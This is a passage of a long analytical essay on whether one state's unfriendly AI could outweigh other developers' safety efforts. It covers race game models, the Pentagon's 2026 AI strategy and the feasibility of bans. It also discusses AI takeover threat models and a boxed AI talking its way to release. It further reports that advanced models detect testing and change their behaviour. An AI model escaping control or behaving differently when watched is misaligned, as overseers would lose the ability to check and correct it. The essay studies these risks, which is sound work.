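# Could one state's unfriendly AI defeat everyone else's safety efforts?

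## The claim, its terms and its five premises

One claim in the debate over AI risk is that a single highly capable unfriendly AI, built by one state or agency, could outweigh the safety efforts of every other developer. An AI is unfriendly if its actions would gravely harm people, either because it is misaligned (it pursues goals its developers did not intend) or because it faithfully serves an owner who means harm.

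Suppose ten organisations can build the most advanced AI. Nine test their systems for months, hold back the ones that fail and share what they learn about safety. The tenth is a secret defence agency with orders to build it before a rival does. It has no outside inspectors and switches its system on without those tests. The world's safety then depends on what the agency's system can do and how others can respond.

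The argument is mostly about superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says a superintelligence might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or field mice.

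In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how AI might cover that distance quickly. He proposed that machines would one day be clever enough to make themselves cleverer. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues retell his idea in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, saying that the improved machines would find further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues describe the loop in present-day terms, with AI helping to write better algorithms, design better chips and produce those chips at scale, and each gain yielding AI that is better at the next round. They think the early stages are arguably visible already in the work AI coding agents do in AI engineering, though they also cite sceptics who doubt that the loop will go far.

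Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend for it. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines success for superintelligence as avoiding loss of control while still getting the main benefits. A hostile government might achieve both with its own AI, and its neighbours would be no safer. So it helps to distinguish two kinds of well-behaved AI. An intent-aligned AI does what its operators want, whether or not that is good for anyone else. A pro-human AI reliably acts to protect people in general, including against other AIs.

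### Three cases that get run together

The defence agency could bring about a disaster in at least three ways, and arguments about "rogue AI" slide between them.

The *escaped AI* is misaligned. It escapes the agency's control and, without anyone ordering an attack, acts against everyone, including the agency's own country. The *obedient AI* works as its makers hoped, and they want to subdue or destroy other countries. The *turned weapon* begins as an obedient AI. A state builds it for war, connects it to weapons and networks, and lets it act without waiting for approval, but its goals later diverge from those of its commanders.

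Rendall and colleagues use the language of international relations to distinguish an AI that obeys its state from one that escapes control. A state that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn the present anarchy among states into a hierarchy with itself at the top. A superintelligence that escaped control might take the top place itself. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis found the same two fears in public debate, that nobody would be able to control the machines and that malevolent people would have better machines to serve them.

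The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better alignment techniques help against escape, but they do nothing to stop an obedient AI. They may well make one easier to get, since few rulers would entrust a war to a machine that might ignore them. This problem arises when Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, discuss selling alignment tools to every developer. Buyers would have good reason to use the tools, which protect owners by keeping an AI on its owner's goals, but an owner could still choose a dangerous goal.

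Some people deny that anything like today's methods could produce an obedient superintelligence. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book against building superintelligence, holds that it makes no difference whether "good guys" or "bad guys" get there first, because AI researchers are "flying blind" and the machine does not take on its builder's intentions. If that is right, a hostile state's project ends in an escaped AI, but so do the projects of the nine careful developers if they go on to build superintelligence, and the tenth poses no special danger. The claim about a single bad actor is therefore worth examining only if we assume that care can prevent this outcome, at least for developers willing to make the effort.

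### What it would take to "outweigh" everyone else

The most demanding reading is that the unfriendly AI, or the state behind it, defeats all the others and keeps them subdued, which the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage. Being the strongest single actor is not enough, because the agency's AI would have to beat the nine others combined, along with their countries' armies and police forces.

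A lower bar is irreversible harm, which the AI could cause before anyone stops it, even if it loses in the end. Turchin and colleagues raise this as an objection to relying on many AIs for protection, since one dangerous AI acting locally might still kill everybody, for example with a very large cobalt bomb or an engineered virus. Harm of this sort may not need superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. An attack that shut down power grids for a month would be a disaster, but it wouldn't meet this bar because it would leave the nine careful developers and most of their work in place.

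The agency could also undo the others' caution without attacking anyone. If the nine believe that it is close to superintelligence, each may decide that it has no time for months of testing. The result would be a race, in which developers give up safety for speed because they fear being beaten. Rendall and colleagues expect the effort to reach AGI first to bring a race to the bottom on safety practices. This reading depends more on the rivals' beliefs than on the agency's AI, which need not even exist. A rumour of a programme might be enough to provoke them, but a perfectly secret programme would not. Any of the ten could then build the AI that does the harm.

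Which reading is plausible also depends on the case. Rulers with an obedient AI presumably want to survive and have something left to rule, so they are more likely to aim for conquest than for a pandemic. An escaped AI or a turned weapon may not share that interest.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists sort shared goods by how individual contributions combine. If each farmer on a low island looks after one stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the rest is, so flood protection is a weakest-link good. With cuts to carbon emissions, every tonne counts the same and the total decides the result. The search for a vaccine is a best-shot good, because one laboratory's success is enough even if the others fail.

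Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, each of the nine careful developers scores 9 for care and the agency scores 1. Whether the ten developers together rate as reckless or nearly safe depends on how their scores are combined. If AI safety is a weakest-link good, the world's score is the minimum, 1. If total effort decides, the score is 82 out of 100. If safety is a best-shot good, the score is the maximum, 9.

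Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, describes something close to the weakest-link rule. A fast takeoff is a very rapid rise in AI capability, and an existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Dewey reasons that if each AI project carries some existential risk, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. If each of *n* projects carries an equal and independent risk *p*, humanity's chance of surviving them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the risks are independent but unequal, it is the product of the chances of surviving each project.

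As an invented example, if each of the nine careful developers ran a 1 per cent risk and the agency ran a 30 per cent risk, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 64 per cent. If the nine cut their own risk to zero, that chance would rise to 70 per cent, the highest it could go while the agency's risk stayed the same. If the agency alone cut its risk to 1 per cent, the chance would rise to about 90 per cent. There may also be more than one such agency. Dewey warns that a good number of projects may lack the means or the will to pay for robust control, and that a workable strategy has to allow for them.

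The calculation assumes that no project's success protects anyone against another project's failure, and its conclusion depends on this. If one careful developer's AI could shield the whole world, safety would be closer to a best-shot good. If the careful developers' AIs could pool their strength, safety would depend on their combined strength. Anyone who claims that a single unfriendly AI could defeat everyone else's safety efforts therefore has to show that safety follows the weakest-link rule. The sea wall analogy does not show this.

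Another possible solution is to make AI systems both safe and efficient. According to Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, such systems would address the most serious concerns however badly society coordinated. Developers would gain nothing by skipping safety, so even a hurried agency would have little reason to do it. This would raise standards among the least careful developers without anyone having to enforce them. It would work well against carelessness but do little about a state that wants a weapon.

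### Local and global safety

Turchin and colleagues call what the nine developers have achieved a local safety solution, and what they lack a global one. A local solution affects one AI. Examples are alignment and "boxing", which means confining an AI so that it cannot act on the outside world. A global solution ensures that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. Turchin and colleagues argue that a local solution which cannot spread everywhere "cannot in itself determine the course of human history", because other AIs with other properties may appear. A local solution can become global if something such as an international agreement spreads it, or if the first AI that uses it becomes the only global power.

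They sort the global solutions into four kinds, mainly by how many advanced AIs end up existing:

- No AI. Governments ban the technology, restrict something scarce that it depends on, such as chip factories, or destroy the means of making it.
- One AI. The first superintelligence prevents anyone from creating another.
- Many AIs. A net of AIs watches its own members and outsiders and acts as a police force, much as an immune system stops a single cancerous cell from growing without limit.
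- Humans inside AI. People become part of the advanced systems, through brain implants, for instance, or computer copies of human minds.

The list matches the economists' rules fairly well. A ban tries to remove the weakest link, the one-AI solution depends entirely on the best shot, and the net relies on total effort. Humans inside AI fit less neatly. The authors point out that such a system would need its own police, in case a more powerful AI arose within it that no longer needed people.

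If the one-AI solution required an American AI to stop a Chinese one from coming into existence, doing so could be an act of war, and a rival that saw the plan coming might strike first. Anyone could also use the same mechanism. Turchin and colleagues describe a superpower that builds the first AI in a secret programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and combines it with the nuclear weapons, secret intelligence and large sums of money the state already has. This would be a global solution if the careful developers controlled the AI, but the disaster they fear if the defence agency did.

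The three authors do not themselves conclude that one bad AI must win. They reject a ban because they think it would be unethical to forgo AI's benefits and because a ban would be ineffective against the pressure to build AI. They put more hope in local approaches that could grow into an AI police force, such as collections of narrow AI services or safety sold as a service, the way companies sell antivirus software.

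### Where the argument came from

An early version of the claim appears in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was deathly afraid of it, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage. He argued that forbidding these advances by law "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

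Vinge then considered two kinds of safeguard: confining the machine and building rules into it. To show why confinement would fail, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner, he argued, would have years of subjective time and could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than machines without them, and that competition would favour the unrestricted and more dangerous models.

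That second argument explains why the careless developer should come out ahead, and the claim depends heavily on it. Vinge asserted that safety reduces ability but did not demonstrate it. Arbital's hope for systems that are both safe and efficient contradicts his assertion.

Seven years later Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the worry beyond AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and protected information, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. These technologies could also copy themselves, while a bomb goes off only once. Joy thought defensive shields either could not be built in time or would be as dangerous as what they were meant to stop, so the only option left was to give up the most dangerous research.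 McGinnis later said that doing so would empower "the worst nations on earth".

This use of "friendly" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) defines "Friendly AI" as actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, taken by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers how a system behaves, whatever its internal workings. Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence, since AI might very quickly improve far past the human level. He also held that the good from success and the harm from failure both grow without limit as the AI becomes more powerful. On that view, it matters a great deal whether the most powerful AI is friendly.

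McGinnis defined friendly AI more weakly, as AI that "will not autonomously decide to harm humans". Because of the word "autonomously", an AI that bombed cities on a general's orders would count as friendly. A discussion of hostile states therefore needs a broader sense of "unfriendly" that also covers AI that harms people on orders. McGinnis also put forward an early form of the main counterargument. He suggested that if friendly AI kept a head start in computing power, it could help people find ways to prevent the dangers from other kinds of AI, though he admitted that success was not guaranteed. But if the agency has the head start, the same reasoning favours the agency.

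### The argument in five premises

Put together from these pieces, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone will build it. At least one state or agency will make a highly capable AI, either with too little care or with hostile intent.
2. Others cannot prevent it. Neither a prohibition, meaning a legal ban on AI above some level, nor threats nor sabotage will stop a determined builder in time.
3. It can gain a large enough lead. The project can get so many months of progress ahead of the next one that rivals cannot match what its AI does.
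4. Attack beats defence. With equal resources on both sides, doing grave harm is easier than protecting against it.
5. Other AIs will not contain it. The AIs that might hold it in check are too few, too slow or too restricted, or they fail to act for the people relying on them.

Therefore one unfriendly AI could outweigh everyone else's efforts.

The last three premises can partly substitute for one another, as a crude model shows. Suppose each of the nine careful developers has one unit of AI strength, and one unit of attack cancels *k* units of defence. If all nine act together, the agency's AI needs more than 9/*k* units to defeat them. When attack and defence are evenly matched, *k* is 1 and the agency's AI must be stronger than all nine combined, which requires an enormous lead. When *k* is 20, less than half a unit is enough, so an agency well behind each of its rivals could succeed.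 If only three of the nine join the defence, the threshold falls to a third, whatever *k* is. Real conflicts can't be reduced to one number, but the model shows why someone could accept the conclusion while doubting the intelligence explosion, or while thinking that attack has no special advantage.

The three cases lean on the premises differently.

| Premise | Escaped AI | Obedient AI | Turned weapon |
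|---|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it | Needed; carelessness is enough | Needed; takes hostile rulers and alignment that works | Needed; takes a military programme and a later failure of alignment |
| Others cannot prevent it | Needed; its own state may help to stop it after the escape | Needed in full; the state protects the project throughout | Needed; the state protects it until it turns |
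| Large enough lead | Needed for outright defeat; the AI may have to gather its own resources | Needed for conquest, though the state's forces make up part of it | Needed, but less of it, since the AI already has access to weapons |
| Attack beats defence | Can replace the lead where one irreversible blow is enough | The same, but the rulers must survive their own attack | The same, without the rulers' interest in survival |
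| Other AIs will not contain it | Needed, and the agency's other AIs must fail as well | Needed of other countries' AIs | Needed, and its own side's AIs must fail as well |

These entries apply to outright defeat and irreversible harm. The agency could frighten the nine developers into abandoning their caution even if none of the five premises were true. It is enough that they believe the agency will build its AI, that they cannot stop it, and that coming second would be ruinous.

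## Why a state might build it without enough care

Fear of losing to a rival may be enough to make a government build a dangerous AI, even when its officials know the risk and would much rather avoid it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a small mathematical model of how this could happen.

### How the leader comes to cut safety

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI turns out well. If the winner chose 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent, however careful the other teams were.

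Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams all know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ (a lead in capability here, not in months). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way gives it roughly an *s* − Δ chance of success. If it stands aside, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that prospect at *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore stand aside as long as

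*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), or at 1 if that is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, it can raise its safety to 0.4. If it chose 0.6, the runner-up could win at a safety level of 0.4, for an expected payoff of 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win.

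The most capable team wins in this example, and it still takes a 60 or 80 per cent risk of disaster, though it dreads that outcome and knows the odds exactly. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe a government that prefers catastrophe to its rival's triumph. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think officials could come close to that preference. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

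One of the model's two less intuitive results is that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare public information with two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows any capability, even its own. The table applies their formulas with enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
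|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that has no idea where it stands has to weigh a small improvement in its odds against the added danger, and with two teams the improvement is not worth it here. A team that learns it is weak has little hope of winning safely, so it gambles. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader cuts its precautions if it sees a rival close behind. (Public knowledge is not always the worst case. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer than private knowledge.)

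Adding teams usually increases the danger, as the table shows, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. If capabilities range from 0 to 5, the same change lowers it from 3 per cent to about 1, because only weak teams take risks in that setting and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

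All of this depends on safety measures slowing development. That would no longer hold if systems could be both safe and efficient, which is the hope expressed on Arbital. In the model, every team also has the same correct view of how dangerous its choices are, which can't be expected of real governments.

### Ten judgements and one mistake

Even without a rival, a state might build AI carelessly because it sees less danger than others do. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought in a dozen or two because he thought they would do little harm, and their descendants became a major pest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to show that when any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides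 whether it happens. The more actors there are, the more likely the most optimistic one is to be wrong.

If each of *N* actors has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful project to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For ten actors with a 5 per cent chance each, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Dewey's calculation of humanity's chance of surviving many AI projects uses the same arithmetic, but here *p* is the chance of a misjudgement, which need not end in disaster.

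Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone involved is trying to serve the common good. Rivalry or greed would raise the risk. They also assume that the errors are independent, which probably makes the 40 per cent too high. Governments read much the same research and hire people with similar training, so they are likely to be right or wrong together. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the figure would fall back to 5 per cent.

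It is also unclear how many actors to count. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 artificial general intelligence programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that the first project to build a superintelligence will need the resources of a rich state with its own AI companies, data centres and chip factories. If so, most of the 72 programmes could not build one today. Ten may be too high an estimate for now, though cheaper methods would raise the number.

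The optimist could correct for the curse by asking why everyone else has declined. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an actor on its own should proceed if its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With two actors the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it reaches 1, which is the size of a typical error in their estimates. A government that thinks its rivals are holding back because they are weak or short of money has no reason to make this correction. Rendall and colleagues point out that the curse has a helpful counterpart, because if a single state solves alignment and shares the solution, others are likely to adopt it.

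### A prisoner's dilemma, or a lack of trust

The popular case for racing is that "we" would like to stop, but if we don't build it they will, and that would be worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* interprets this as a claim that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If that describes the AI race, at least one side will almost certainly build carelessly, and probably both will.

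Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when it does. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to *x*. Once either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

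(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 20. The table shows one country's expected payoff with these values when the harm from the risk is 10 and when it is 30.

| Country's choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, risk costs 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerate, risk costs 10 | 70 | 50 |
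| Baseline, risk costs 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate, risk costs 30 | 50 | 30 |

If the risk counts as a loss of 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. At a loss of 30, it does better by accelerating only if the rival accelerates too. Mutual caution and mutual racing are then both stable, but both countries prefer mutual caution. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

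In both versions, a country should race if it expects its rival to. This is partly because the model applies the full cost as soon as one country accelerates, so a second racer adds no further danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work might change. With the numbers above, if a second racer added more than 20 to the cost, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival were already racing.

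They also assume that both countries see the same risk. If one government instead puts the harm from that risk at 10 and the other puts it at 30, the first accelerates. The second would have preferred mutual caution, but once the first accelerates, it expects a payoff of 30 from racing and 10 from holding back, so it accelerates too. The less worried government determines the outcome for both, much as the most optimistic actor does in the unilateralist's curse.

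Timing matters too. Abraham and colleagues extend the model to many rounds, in each of which AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*. If both countries earn *C* per round from cautious progress and a country that accelerates alone earns *F*, and each country sticks to one strategy throughout, caution is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

If the risk is 10 and there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive this round, *C* has to exceed *F* by a little over 1. If the chance is only 50 per cent, *C* has to exceed *F* by more than 10. So where the prize outweighs the perceived risk, restraint becomes harder to sustain as people come to think AGI is near. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another set of game models from the research organisation RAND, suggests that existential risks that accumulate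 over time could instead create conditions for cooperation.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman think that anyone who accepts the case for racing has already accepted that the risk is high. The case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue from them.

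An AI that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm the state that built it, if that state lost control. The AI would give its builder a decisive advantage over other countries only if its capability rose very fast, since slower progress would give them time to catch up. But control is hardest when progress is very fast, because methods that work on one system may fail on a far stronger one and nobody has time to develop new ones. A rival that expected to be at the winner's mercy would also have reason to attack the project before it finished. And the few people in charge of a successful project would have the same advantage over their own country. If the United States won, those people might end the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

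Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the coordination game. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. In the RAND model, with the numbers used above and a risk cost of 30, it would need to be more than two-thirds sure. Both sets of numbers are made up, so neither threshold is a forecast. But the gap between them shows that we learn little about whether states will hold back from calling the race a trust dilemma, unless we also know how much trust holding back requires.

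The trap gives a well-informed government a good reason not to start a race, but it is less likely to deter a government that thinks one is under way. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling its superintelligence. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate everyone else. A state that regards its own subjugation as no better than human extinction will accept a 10 per cent risk of losing control to avoid the 20 per cent risk that comes with abstaining.

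The trap argument also does not apply to every kind of ruler. A dictator may welcome the concentration of power that a democracy ought to fear. A state bent on conquest does not fit the assumption that states mainly want security. An official who believes in the military advantage but thinks loss of control is science fiction will see a large gain and a small risk. The argument is weakest for these governments, which are also the most likely to act like the reckless agency.

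### Racing to gain room for safety

Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that the danger of misalignment is a reason to go faster. He is a former OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and he thinks the free world's survival will be at stake in the race. *Summary of Situational Awareness* lays out his argument that vastly superhuman AI would follow about a year after AGI, that aligning it is hard but probably possible, and that a Chinese victory might make a stable totalitarian world regime possible. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra alignment work at the critical moment.

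The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a longer lead increases safety if enmity stays the same. But a sprint for supremacy is also likely to frighten the other side and increase enmity. If the United States doubled its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1, its safety level would stay at 0.4.

Katzke and Futerman add that an American lead large enough to leave time for safety work would also give China a motive for war. China would have less reason to attack the American project if it thought it could still win, but the race would then have to be very close, and the United States would not have the buffer that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work.

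Rendall and colleagues doubt that a winner would use its lead to make its AI safer. They say Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. In Armstrong's model, the leader automatically gives up some of its lead for safety because it knows the odds of disaster and cares about them. A government that sees no danger would keep its lead or use it to go even faster.

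Specialists also disagree about whether speed itself is dangerous. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners, and that companies are already doing so. Sarah Kreps is more worried about a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable.

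Her hope for transparency seems to conflict with Armstrong's finding that information makes races more dangerous, but they partly concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong's model, the harmful knowledge is about how capable each team is. In a coordination game, each side needs to know what the other is doing, and in particular whether it has accelerated. A state that could prove its caution without revealing how advanced its models are would get the benefit of transparency without the danger Armstrong describes.

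States have another option besides racing or slowing down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand advanced AI, whoever builds it, by making its systems more resilient and learning to counter hostile military uses. If that worked, coming second would be less harmful, which would weaken the main reason for carelessness.

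### What the Pentagon has ordered

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent the Pentagon's leaders an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). It is meant to make the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He makes the trade-off in Armstrong's model explicit by telling the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

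Hegseth orders the department's AI office to be able to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, and to report monthly on its deployment speed. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law. In remarks in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he says the department now treats barriers in areas such as testing and contracting as operational risks.

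This is good evidence that a powerful state can knowingly put speed before safety, but it is weaker evidence about how a state would build superintelligence. Hegseth does not define "imperfect alignment", which could mean anything from a chatbot that gives poor answers to an agent that ignores its orders. His strategy is mostly about adopting AI that companies have already made. One of its seven lead projects would use AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another would give AI models to three million staff. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano describe plans to run commercial models such as Grok on classified and unclassified networks. None of the seven projects aims to build a superintelligence, although the Department of War keeps some further initiatives in classified annexes.

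A state can adopt military AI without trying to build superintelligence, and the two create different dangers. Adoption gives the turned weapon its access to weapons and networks, and it can go wrong with systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Defeating everyone else's AIs would take a far more capable system, which someone has to develop. But under the 30-day rule, if a company released such a system, the Pentagon would aim to have it in service within a month, so a state could be the careless party without running a development project of its own.

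The strategy also affects what developers can refuse. Hegseth wants models without usage limits that might rule out lawful military applications, and he gives officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to the department's AI contracts. Anthropic did not want the government to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

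The dispute is about what a state may do with an AI that obeys it, so it bears more on the obedient AI and the turned weapon than on the escaped one. Hegseth is also pushing for adoption, and wants autonomy throughout the armed forces. In the Department of War strategy, he orders the services to build AI and autonomous systems into their planning, tactics and experiments, and exercises that make no meaningful use of them face a funding review.

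### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

American arguments for speed usually assume that China is racing towards the same goal, but Rendall and colleagues find little public sign of this. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is clearly talking or acting as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those people probably believe the story, but others may be exaggerating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that stand to gain.

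Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may be concentrating on building the most advanced models, while China puts more weight on spreading AI through its economy. A country focused on spreading AI could compete hard in the field, and adopt a great deal of AI for its army, without trying to build a superintelligence.

This evidence is limited because a secret programme would leave few public traces. Rendall and colleagues restrict their claim to what China says and does in public, and they cite in their notes a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Meanwhile, Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in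 a race.

They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. Both game models predict this, because in each a state that expects its rival to race should race too. An American official who wrongly believes today that China is racing could be right in a few years, partly because the official acted on that belief.

### Fear of one's own weapons

Generals want weapons that obey them, and a government that builds a superintelligence would be the first to lose control of it. This is a serious objection to the premise that a state might build one carelessly, because even a ruthless state has a selfish reason to take care. Rendall and colleagues add that no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so each has reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices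 that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

How much this restrains leaders depends on what they believe. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experience it first-hand. That would make them less likely to start a war over a rival's project, but also less likely to take enough care with their own. The world has avoided nuclear war so far, and many governments now act as if deterrence will always work. If military AI follows orders for a few years, leaders might become just as confident that it always will.

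Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. A government could therefore test an unsafe AI, find nothing wrong and deploy it in good faith.

Some states have also accepted less control over their weapons because they feared an enemy more than losing control. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for letting a machine decide on a nuclear launch. Rendall and colleagues think such automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. A state in that position could know that its AI might escape control and still decide that waiting was riskier.

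## Whether a ban could stop a determined state

A government that fears its rivals more than its own AI might still hold back if its rivals had to do the same and it could check that they did. Joy made this argument for an agreed ban in 2000, calling it "relinquishment". He expected verification to be difficult but possible, since arms controllers had already worked on it for treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention. He also wanted scientists and engineers to take something like the Hippocratic oath and to speak up when others broke it.

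Ten years later McGinnis called such prohibitions "certain to be ineffective", at least with the technology and politics of the day. He reasoned that computing power matters too much to national defence for any state to give it up alone. Only a global agreement that included governments like those of Iran and North Korea would work, and experience with nuclear arms suggested that nobody could persuade them. Inspectors would also find AI harder to police than bombs. A bomb takes a few known technologies and a lot of heavy industrial equipment, whereas there are many routes to advanced AI, some undiscovered, and people can do the research in a garage. If the United States stopped anyway, rogue states would have even more reason to continue.

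He was equally skeptical of the oath. Many scientists would refuse to take it, many governments would not let them keep it, and private industry would pay them well to break it. Even scientists who meant to keep it could hardly predict which discoveries would advance AI in the long run.

### McGinnis's argument after sixteen years

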